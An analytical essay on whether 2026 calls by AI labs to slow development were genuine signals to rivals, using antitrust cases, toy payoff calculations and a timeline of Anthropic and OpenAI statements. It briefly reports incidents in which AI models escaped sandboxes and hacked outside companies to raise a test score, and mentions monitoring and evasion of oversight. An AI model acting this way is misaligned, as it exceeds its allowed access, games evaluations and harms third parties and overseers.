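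A case from another industry shows that a company can address a competitor through a message officially meant for investors. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with stock analysts to propose an end to a price war. Valassis had only one rival in that market and knew the rival would be following the call. The FTC saw no legitimate business reason for Valassis to disclose its plan in such detail. Valassis settled without admitting wrongdoing.

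The case also shows that an offer can be illegal even if it is made publicly. A lab that announces its own safety plans takes less legal risk than one that proposes higher prices at a press conference. An offer to pause if others pause has features of both, and if a company kept repeating it with increasingly detailed terms, a court might have grounds to infer an agreement.

Private dealings are no more reliable than public ones as a sign of goodwill, because secrecy can hide collusion. Suppose two labs secretly agree to delay their next models by six months, which saves each of them $2 billion but makes customers wait for better models. A lab with an enmity of 0.9 counts each dollar its rival gains as a 90-cent loss. It would count the rival's saving as a $1.8 billion loss and still come out $200 million ahead. The labs could describe the delay to each other as a safety measure, and an outsider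 who learned of it would have trouble telling whether it was one.

The labs' case is harder to check because they have a good security reason to withhold the details that would prove it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that those who know about the cryptographic findings appear to be sworn to secrecy, while everyone else works from hints. He wants independent cryptographers briefed and allowed to speak. The NSA can see more than the public, but it isn't neutral, because it breaks codes and may benefit when weaknesses stay hidden. It also isn't responsible for protecting competition.

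Labs could disclose that they are cooperating without disclosing their findings. Under the research act, companies that want protection from triple damages must notify the Justice Department and the FTC, and the government then publishes the participants' names and the general purpose of their project. Competitors and customers would then know whom to question, without attackers learning anything they could use.

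## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Over the next six months the heads of the largest labs repeatedly called for slower progress, mostly addressing governments. In late November OpenAI proposed limits for other labs to adopt, and on 4 December Anthropic answered with its own figures and a counter-proposal.

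| Date in 2026 | Act | Main addressee | Request | What the sender bound itself to | Did the promise depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic's post on AI that builds AI | Governments and other labs | A coordinated way to pause | Nothing firm, though it expected to slow down if others did | Yes |
| 28 July | Employees' petition | The US government | Help in developing tools to slow AI | Nothing | No promise |
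| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Labs and governments | Outside evaluators, common limits, talks with authoritarian states | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No |
| Within days | Altman's and Musk's endorsements | The public | Support for slowing down | Nothing | No promise |
| 15 September | OpenAI's disclosure of talks with Anthropic and Google | Lawmakers | A law on catastrophic risks | Nothing | No promise |
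| November | Amodei's follow-up essay | Legislators | A law with five main elements | Some voluntary steps towards the same framework | No |
| 22 and 30 November | OpenAI's proposal | Other labs | Common limits on capability | Nothing until others agree, but it published its own figures | Yes |
| 4 December | Anthropic's reply | OpenAI | Several measures instead of one | Nothing firm, but it published its own figures | Further collaboration did |

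### An appeal from inside the labs

The June call came in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

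On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to raise their score on a test of hacking skill. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

A week later, employees of the leading labs published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI. Nolan (2026) reports more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, while Constantin (2026) puts the number at 1,134 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia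 Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. He thought they wanted the option of one later, with a third party's support. The petition bound no company, so even a lab with high enmity toward its rivals could let its staff and chief executive sign. Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Saying this was a way to impress legislators without committing OpenAI to anything.

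The petition still gave each lab some information about its rivals. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. A lab's leaders could see from the names that senior people at rival companies shared this view and might therefore accept a joint slowdown.

But wanting a joint slowdown is not a sign of low enmity. Suppose a six-month delay costs a lab $3 billion, and a lab that delays alone also hands its rival $10 billion. As before, each lab minds its rival's gains and welcomes the rival's losses in proportion to its enmity.

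| | Lab with enmity 0.25 | Lab with enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of slowing alone | 3 + 2.5 = $5.5 billion | 3 + 10 = $13 billion |
| Cost of slowing together | 3 − 0.75 = $2.25 billion | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The hostile lab finds it much harder to slow down alone but easier to slow down with its rival, because the rival's loss then makes up for its own. A lab that says it will slow down only if everyone does could therefore have any level of hostility toward its rivals. These calculations leave out the benefit of a lower risk of disaster, which gives both labs another reason to want the delay.

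### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned the general appeal into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that labs now had to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face breach made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents, more capable but no worse behaved, could take over the entire internet.

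Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each lab gives a team of outside examiners continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
- Democratic coordination: labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
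- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them of other labs. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, since an agreed pause could break antitrust law. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, so a lab that joined him would not have to fall behind.

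Amodei was more generous to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach than he had to be. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the breach as one company's failure, mentioned similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and urged every lab to act as if the breach had happened to it. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and its main competitor had just had the worst accident in the industry. A lab that wanted to take OpenAI's customers could have made more of the accident. But a hostile lab might have been just as tactful, because blaming OpenAI would have made a joint slowdown harder to arrange and Anthropic's own incidents would have made the criticism risky.

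Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, a common objection to agreements among the largest labs. Neither man's endorsement committed his company to anything. OpenAI's Pachocki had already called for common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments (Outlook Business, *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*), so OpenAI was not simply following Anthropic.

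The private talks are better evidence that the labs were addressing one another, because the labs could not earn public credit for the talks while they were secret. The talks that Lehane disclosed on 15 September had begun before Amodei's essay. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that OpenAI representatives also told reporters they had talked with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development.

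The labs may have been talking because they wanted to slow down together, while Lehane may have told Washington about the talks because OpenAI wanted credit. Claims Journal reports that he also offered OpenAI's support for bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, saying "Whatever we can get through".

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei promised embedded evaluators regardless of what rivals did, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic has kept the promise. In his November essay, he wrote that the company had begun working with such evaluators. METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, lists among its work an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

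This is a real start, but a single assessment is less than the continuing access to training that Amodei described. The White House accord of September calls for an independent auditor or evaluator for the other labs, but doesn't require the auditor or evaluator to work inside the company day to day.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators would remain independent. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that for the same work will sooner or later apply for jobs at Anthropic, while those paid as much will depend on people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement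 to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. That matters to OpenAI as much as to the public, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down would need to know that the evaluators could report a broken promise even if Anthropic objected.

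METR also examines OpenAI's work, so by admitting METR, Anthropic risked its secrets leaking to a rival. A lab hostile to OpenAI would mind such a leak more than a friendly one would, so accepting the risk is some evidence that Anthropic was not hostile. But METR has strong reasons to keep secrets, so the difference is probably small. Anthropic also stood to gain if governments required its competitors to adopt a practice it already had. The commitment is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to let outsiders check its work, but weak evidence about what it thought of OpenAI.

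### Elections, share sales and regulatory capture

A sceptic can explain all of this without assuming that the labs cared what their rivals thought. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press (AP) that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The likely rewards, according to the AP, were political gains before the November midterm elections and money from share offerings in a nervous market.

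The timing is consistent with a message aimed at investors and voters. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed a draft for its share offering in early June. Within days, the company called for a way to pause AI. Amodei's September essay came shortly before the company's October filing and less than two months before the elections. An investor who believed the warnings about AI's dangerous power might want a share of a company that could build it and seemed careful enough to be trusted with it.

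The companies may also have benefited from a change of subject. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. The AP's report also listed data centres' environmental effects, uncontrolled hacking and mass surveillance as subjects the companies would find less comfortable. When Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September and called for a pause, the companies used the occasion to highlight their own safety work.

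David Sacks, Trump's adviser, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Another objection is that labs that really feared their next models could stop building them without a law, either on their own or by agreement with one another. On this view, asking Washington to impose restraint lets labs appear to want it while they carry on as before, and the request is especially safe when the president has said he will refuse.

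Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but still accuses him of something close to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make other labs adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has, and Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

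Anthropic's lead strengthens the objection. A limit on the speed of progress tends to preserve the labs' current ranking, so the leading lab gains most. A leader with high enmity might propose such a limit for that reason. Support from a lab that had fallen behind would be more informative, if that lab did more than endorse the limit.

### What the companies risked by speaking

Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. The record supports this, so the company clearly did not invent its position to sell shares in autumn 2026. Amodei's September essay cites his July 2023 testimony to the Senate, and in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he argued in June 2026 that the government should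 be able to stop dangerous models.

That record covers regulation better than slowing down. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. His call for pacing was therefore new, and it came when both the danger and the outside rewards were growing.

His November essay is harder to reconcile with regulatory capture. In it, he proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing of the most capable models. Companies that lobby for federal rules often want those rules to replace stricter state laws or protect them from lawsuits. Amodei instead wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that states should be free to go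 further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. These terms would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors, although the largest labs could bear them most easily.

One passage in the November essay would have discouraged a rival who read it closely. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In June, the company had asked for a way to pause and said it expected to use one if others did. Pacing is milder than a pause, so the two statements do not directly contradict each other, but OpenAI could reasonably have wondered how much of the June offer still applied.

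OpenAI answered the sceptics mainly by pointing out that it had stopped training twice, after the Hugging Face breach in July and after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox in September. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A pause by one lab helps its competitors, and OpenAI's competitors had promised nothing in return, so this is the kind of sacrifice a hostile lab would most want to avoid.

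However, each pause followed an accident. A hostile lab would also have stopped to repair a sandbox that its models could escape, since another breach could bring lawsuits and government restrictions. Any time OpenAI stayed paused after fixing the fault would be better evidence than the pause itself. OpenAI also used the pause publicly when its spokeswoman mentioned it in response to an Associated Press question about the company's motives.

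The labs angered the administration, which would be surprising if they were trying to please it. On Monday 14 September, Trump belittled the push for a slowdown in a series of posts and called the fears behind it "a hoax". Lehane revealed the talks with Anthropic and Google the next day. Trump had power over both companies' models, so they took some risk. But other politicians were also listening, including members of both parties who were drafting AI bills, and some voters may have thought better of the labs because Trump attacked them. Anger from one audience makes an act more convincing only to the extent that it offsets the rewards from other audiences.

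Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, also reports alarm among start-ups that buy from the two labs. A start-up that has planned its product around better models might switch to a lab that has not promised to slow down. A lab that is hostile to its competitors would mind losing customers to them more than a friendly lab would. The risk of losing customers was smaller because the two main suppliers called together for pacing.

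Antitrust law only partly answers the complaint that the labs could simply agree not to build. A private agreement to pause may be illegal, but the law allows any lab to stop on its own. The petition's signatories said they had not done so because a lab that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful competitors. That reason may be sound, but it is also the one a lab with high enmity would feel most strongly.

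### What investors heard

A company's statements to investors are a useful check on its promises to everyone else. US law lets people who buy newly issued shares sue over misleading statements or important omissions in the offering documents. A company that intends to slow AI development therefore has to consider telling these buyers that doing so could reduce its revenue.

Before its October filing, Anthropic was telling investors that its total market was $30 trillion, the revenue available if it won every possible customer. Karpf treats the figure as a sign that Amodei put his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries. The figure does not contradict the September essay, because a delay of a year or two would postpone sales in a market that large without shrinking it. Promising investors faster releases than a company that paced its development could deliver would contradict the essay.

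The October filing is good evidence of Anthropic's intentions only where it goes beyond routine warnings. Lawyers list almost every imaginable risk in such documents, so a sentence saying that safety measures may hurt sales would be weak evidence. Revenue forecasts or spending plans that already allowed for a delay would be much stronger evidence, because Anthropic would have had to present a less attractive business to potential investors.

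Anthropic went on discussing limits with OpenAI in December, even though both of the rewards that the Associated Press had named were by then mostly in the past for Anthropic. By late November it was a public company worth about $1.2 trillion, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), and the midterm elections were over. It still had a share price to protect, so some outside reward remained. OpenAI was still private, with its own offering to come.

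### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) addressed other developers more directly than anyone had before. On 22 November he proposed that labs use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their progress and set common limits.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, the model's loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, so its perplexity was about 2.7. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.70, the perplexity would be 2.0.

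OpenAI runs the test on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. Its models began to solve open mathematics problems when their loss on the test reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that labs commit to not crossing a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested that one sufficient advance would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

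Such a limit could matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken more than two and a half years at the earlier rate, but takes less than five months at the recent one.

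Competitors could make the same calculation, and Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave them "a clearer picture of where we stand". He wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. That sentence linked to Amodei's September essay, so he evidently had Anthropic in mind.

Publishing the figures is more direct evidence about a lab's enmity than calling for a joint limit, because publishing helped rivals whether or not they agreed to anything. Suppose the figures are worth 4 to a rival, and the lab that publishes them gets a reward worth 2 from the public and investors. A lab with an enmity of 0.25 counts the rival's gain as a loss of 1, so it gains 1 overall by publishing. A lab with an enmity of 1 counts the rival's gain as a loss of 4 and would lose 2 overall, so it does not publish.

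The result changes if the lab expects the rival to publish its own figures in return. Suppose those figures would be worth 4 to the lab. The hostile lab breaks even if it thinks there is a 50% chance of getting them, and above that it publishes too. OpenAI had some reason to hope for a response, since Amodei had been asking for coordination for months. It also had a financial reason to publish, because it wanted to sell shares and the curve showed that progress had sped up sevenfold. Altman promoted the post as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

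The disclosure may also have led rival labs to speed up, which OpenAI did not want. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a lab may hurry when it learns that a competitor is moving faster than expected. Pachocki was therefore giving competitors a new reason to race towards the limit he was asking them to agree on.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made the proposal company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their two principles are that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. But Constantin points out that they did not say where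 the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He addressed Pachocki's proposal by name, called it "a valuable contribution" and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". He published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind".

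Kaplan also argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists three drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Labs can change their loss figures by altering how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

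Kaplan supported his first point with OpenAI's own models, comparing their loss with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

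Loss is also hard to compare across labs. Each lab measures it on its own code, so Kaplan thought outsiders could compare how fast the curves fall but not the numbers themselves. The labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A lab that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens gets an average loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 gets 0.72 and seems far ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. A single limit applied to both without adjusting for this difference would therefore restrict Anthropic first.

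A hostile lab might propose such a yardstick for this reason, and a hostile rival might object to it for the same reason, but there is little evidence of either motive here. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which leaves room for a correction. Kaplan's objections are technically sound, and others had raised two of them before he did. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the proposal but also complained that perplexity ignores later training and that scores are hard to compare across model families.

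Kaplan suggested that labs instead measure a combination of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage. He planned to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the use of embedded evaluators, an outside check that OpenAI's two posts had left out.

Outside pressure could partly explain this reply. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its scores or explain why perplexity was a poor measure, and Ajeya Cotra of METR had said she hoped other companies would follow OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI and added that it had shared more than Anthropic had. Anthropic recruits from the people who read such comments, and silence would have embarrassed it, so even a hostile lab might have published its curve. Pressure is a weaker explanation for why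 Kaplan proposed other measures and offered to work on them with OpenAI, because a curve and a list of objections would probably have satisfied the critics.

### Why an offer to a rival is different

In September Amodei and Altman could call for limits without much risk that anyone would impose them. Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law before the end of the year, and Trump was against one. A lab that didn't want limits could have made the same appeal and won approval for it without changing its plans. OpenAI took a greater risk in November because it proposed limits to other labs, which could have accepted them.

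Suppose any lab that calls for a limit gains 1 in goodwill. If the limit takes effect, a lab that wants it gains 3 and a lab that is bluffing loses 10.

| Who has to agree | Chance of agreement | Bluffing lab's expected result | Sincere lab's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5% | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 1 + 0.15 = +1.15 |
| A rival | 30% | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 0.9 = +1.9 |

Both labs appeal to the government, so observers can't use an appeal to tell which one is bluffing. Only the sincere lab makes the offer to its rival. In this example, bluffing stops being worthwhile once the chance of agreement passes 10%. An appeal to a government that was ready to act would be just as informative as an offer to a rival. If the rival was certain to refuse, the offer would be as uninformative as the September appeals.

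The test shows whether a lab wants a limit, but not how hostile it is to its rivals. A hostile lab may want a limit because a joint slowdown would hold its rivals back too.

OpenAI's proposal only partly passes this test. It included no numerical limit, inspector or penalty, so Anthropic could accept little except further discussion. OpenAI could have welcomed Anthropic's agreement and then spent months arguing about where to set the first limit. But a complete proposal with a fixed number would have looked more like a demand, and labs that worked out every detail between themselves would have come closer to an illegal agreement.

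A named rival's answer, unlike a government's, also helps show what terms the rival might accept. OpenAI would have learned something about those terms whether Anthropic accepted the yardstick, refused it, ignored it or offered changes. When Amodei proposed a law in November, OpenAI's silence would have meant little, because he was asking Congress. OpenAI learned from Kaplan's changes that Anthropic would not accept a limit on loss alone, that it worried most about AI taking over AI research, and that it wanted outsiders to check the results. All three points would be useful to a negotiator but of interest to few voters or investors.

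A lab can also use counter-offers to stall. If it keeps proposing better measures, it can look cooperative for years without accepting any limit, and a technical subject like this one gives it many chances to do so. Kaplan's reply could be the start of stalling or of a real negotiation. Negotiation would seem more likely if Anthropic backed a measure that would restrict Anthropic first, or if OpenAI accepted one that would restrict OpenAI first.

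In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point." The companies could settle one of Kaplan's objections fairly easily. If evaluators scored both companies' models on the same unpublished code and divided total loss by text length instead of the number of tokens, the results would be comparable. METR has already investigated an accident at one company and research at the other. However, each lab would learn more precisely how far ahead or behind it was, and a lab that found itself slightly behind might then be less willing to stop.

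## Features that show an act is addressed to rivals

Nobody can observe a company's intentions directly, so Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true. The cases suggest eight features to look for, all of which can mislead. Some help show whether a lab was addressing its rivals, and others help show how hostile it is to them.

Published work on credible signals in AI mostly addresses a slightly different question. Brundage calls an AI developer benign if outsiders can be confident that it will not cause or enable a catastrophe through carelessness, that its statements about risks and about how people use its technology are complete and accurate, that it has no plans to harm others, and that outsiders would have early warning if that changed. Brundage deliberately leaves out economic harm to competitors, so a lab could prove that it was benign and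 still want to drive its rival out of business.

### Who could see it, and who knew first

Keeping an act private suggests it is meant for rivals, because a lab can't win over voters or customers with something they never see. The best example is the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about slowing down, which began before OpenAI told Washington about them. By contrast, when Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the 2026 accord, he stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine.

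Privacy shows who was listening, but not whether the speaker was sincere. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk. Antitrust law gives labs a reason to make sincere offers in public. Private channels can also become less private. Anthropic reports that the Frontier Model Forum announced plans in 2026 to include non-member organisations.

A lab that keeps a warning from its rival isn't necessarily hostile. Ding considers a case where labs can warn defenders about a danger confidentially. In one numerical example, about a third of the advanced labs that report a danger do so this way, because a rival that learned of their progress might speed up. When this option is available, the chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate falls from 61% to 8%. A rival that later discovered a confidential warning might take offence, even though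 the secrecy had helped to prevent a race.

### Whether it would cost a hostile lab more

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their aims, Yoder (2026) argues that a signal's credibility depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, even if an honest sender would lose nothing. The clearest example is the Soviet withdrawal of river-crossing units, which an invading army would have needed.

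A gesture that requires a large sacrifice can still mislead if the sender gains enough from being trusted. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state on course for overwhelming power gains more from reassuring its adversaries than a restrained state does, because it intends to exploit them later. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 10 to a friendly lab but 40 to a hostile lab that would use the time it gains to win outright. If either lab must give up 20 to make a gesture, only the hostile lab will make it.

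Patell and Guest suggest deposits as one remedy. The sender would put assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word. Like a fine, the deposit would have to exceed whatever the sender could gain by cheating.

Friendly labs may also avoid gestures that require a sacrifice. A lab that slows down to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to all the others, just as a peaceful state that cuts its army may tempt a third country to attack. Refusing to make such a gesture is therefore weaker evidence of hostility than it seems.

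### Whether it gives up an edge over this rival

When OpenAI published its loss figures, it gave Anthropic useful information about how fast OpenAI's models were improving. An outside audit is a burden, but it doesn't benefit a particular competitor. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of goodwill only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. An even exchange, such as the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, is less convincing because each side also gains from it.

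The rival may not care much about the advantage it receives. States can agree on one issue and clash on another, and Yoder notes that a hostile state has reason to blame its unfriendly acts on issues the other side considers minor. A lab might share everything it knows about jailbreaks while racing to automate its own research. If its rival mainly fears losing that race, the lab is cooperating on the issue that matters less to the rival.

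Unfriendly acts can be just as ambiguous. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the United States. In Yoder's account, these disputes were a poor guide to American aims on the broader issues Britain cared about most, on which the two countries largely agreed. Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude may be an equally poor guide to whether Anthropic would join a slowdown.

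### Whether a rival could check it and match it

A rival needs to know what to do in return and how to tell whether the other side is doing its part, though a vague promise can win public approval. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, met both of a rival's needs. Brundage cites it as an inspiration for AI and also suggests that competitors build trust by sharing information in small steps, each depending on the other side's last one.

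The 2023 White House commitments were much harder to check. Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, because the text did not say what would count as keeping them. They recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

An offer can mention rivals explicitly and still be too vague for them to use. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a race that leaves no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values and was close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI left the details to later agreements, so rivals could not tell whether they qualified.

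Precise terms can also be unfair. A single limit on loss would have restricted Anthropic before OpenAI because the two companies divide text differently. A vague first offer may only mean that lawyers were worried about antitrust law.

### What it follows

A lab that acts just after a rival's decision is more likely to be answering that rival. The best example is Anthropic's quick reply to OpenAI's proposal for common limits. The 2023 commitments instead followed the government's schedule. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the government as moving "urgently on regulatory action".

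However, an act can easily fall near a bill, election, summit or share sale by chance, because there is nearly always one close by. Suppose only four months of the year are free of such events. An unrelated act will still fall near one 67% of the time. If an act staged for outsiders falls near one 90% of the time, that timing is only about 1.35 times as likely for a staged act as for an unrelated one.

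The date of an announcement may not show when the sender made the decision, as with the American invitation to Soviet experts in July 1985.

### Whether it lasts after the reward ends

A lab that acts mainly to impress outsiders should stop when they lose interest, so continuing after that suggests the act is meant for rivals. The best evidence so far of a lab continuing is that Anthropic was still discussing limits with OpenAI after Anthropic's own share sale, although outsiders could still reward it in some ways.

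Observers can easily confuse what a company says with what it does. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project, that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 commitments from its website less than seven weeks after Trump took office. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Neither deleting the page nor leaving it up would show whether Anthropic was still testing its models.

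A lab can also drop promises because of its rivals, as Anthropic did with some of its own when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster pace gives labs a reason to loosen them further. If a lab drops a promise because of its competitors, the promise was probably not just for show, since the lab was evidently watching its rivals.

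Anthropic now has two documents that could make persistence easier to judge. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers what California's SB 53 and other rules require, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sometimes goes further. Anthropic gets no legal benefit from a safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy, so observers could watch whether the company keeps it.

### Whether the rival responds in kind

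Rivals can often judge better than outsiders whether an offer was useful, so when one gives something back, that suggests it took the offer seriously. Jared Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's loss curve "in kind" is the clearest example in AI.

But an act that looks like a reply to a rival may not be one. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions with the schedule it already had, and separating faster research from purely defensive measures. After Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February, and public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was clearly a response to someone else's progress, but a competitive one. OpenAI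 reported that it had started the work within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

A rival's silence is also ambiguous evidence of whom a signal was meant for. If labs behave like the lagging players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a lab that is behind may ignore an offer it would have accepted if it were ahead. It may also have missed the signal. CSET recommends simulated crises and dialogues with competitors to clarify each side's assumptions. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the Soviet halt, but that doesn't prove Moscow was addressing only Western voters.

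### Whether every audience hears the same thing

A lab that tells governments it will slow down and tells investors it will speed up is misleading at least one of them. Anthropic's messages to the two groups have been fairly consistent. In its leaked prospectus, as Basu notes, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors therefore heard much the same warning as officials did. Anthropic was also very optimistic in the prospectus about its future value, but a company can believe its product is both valuable and dangerous.

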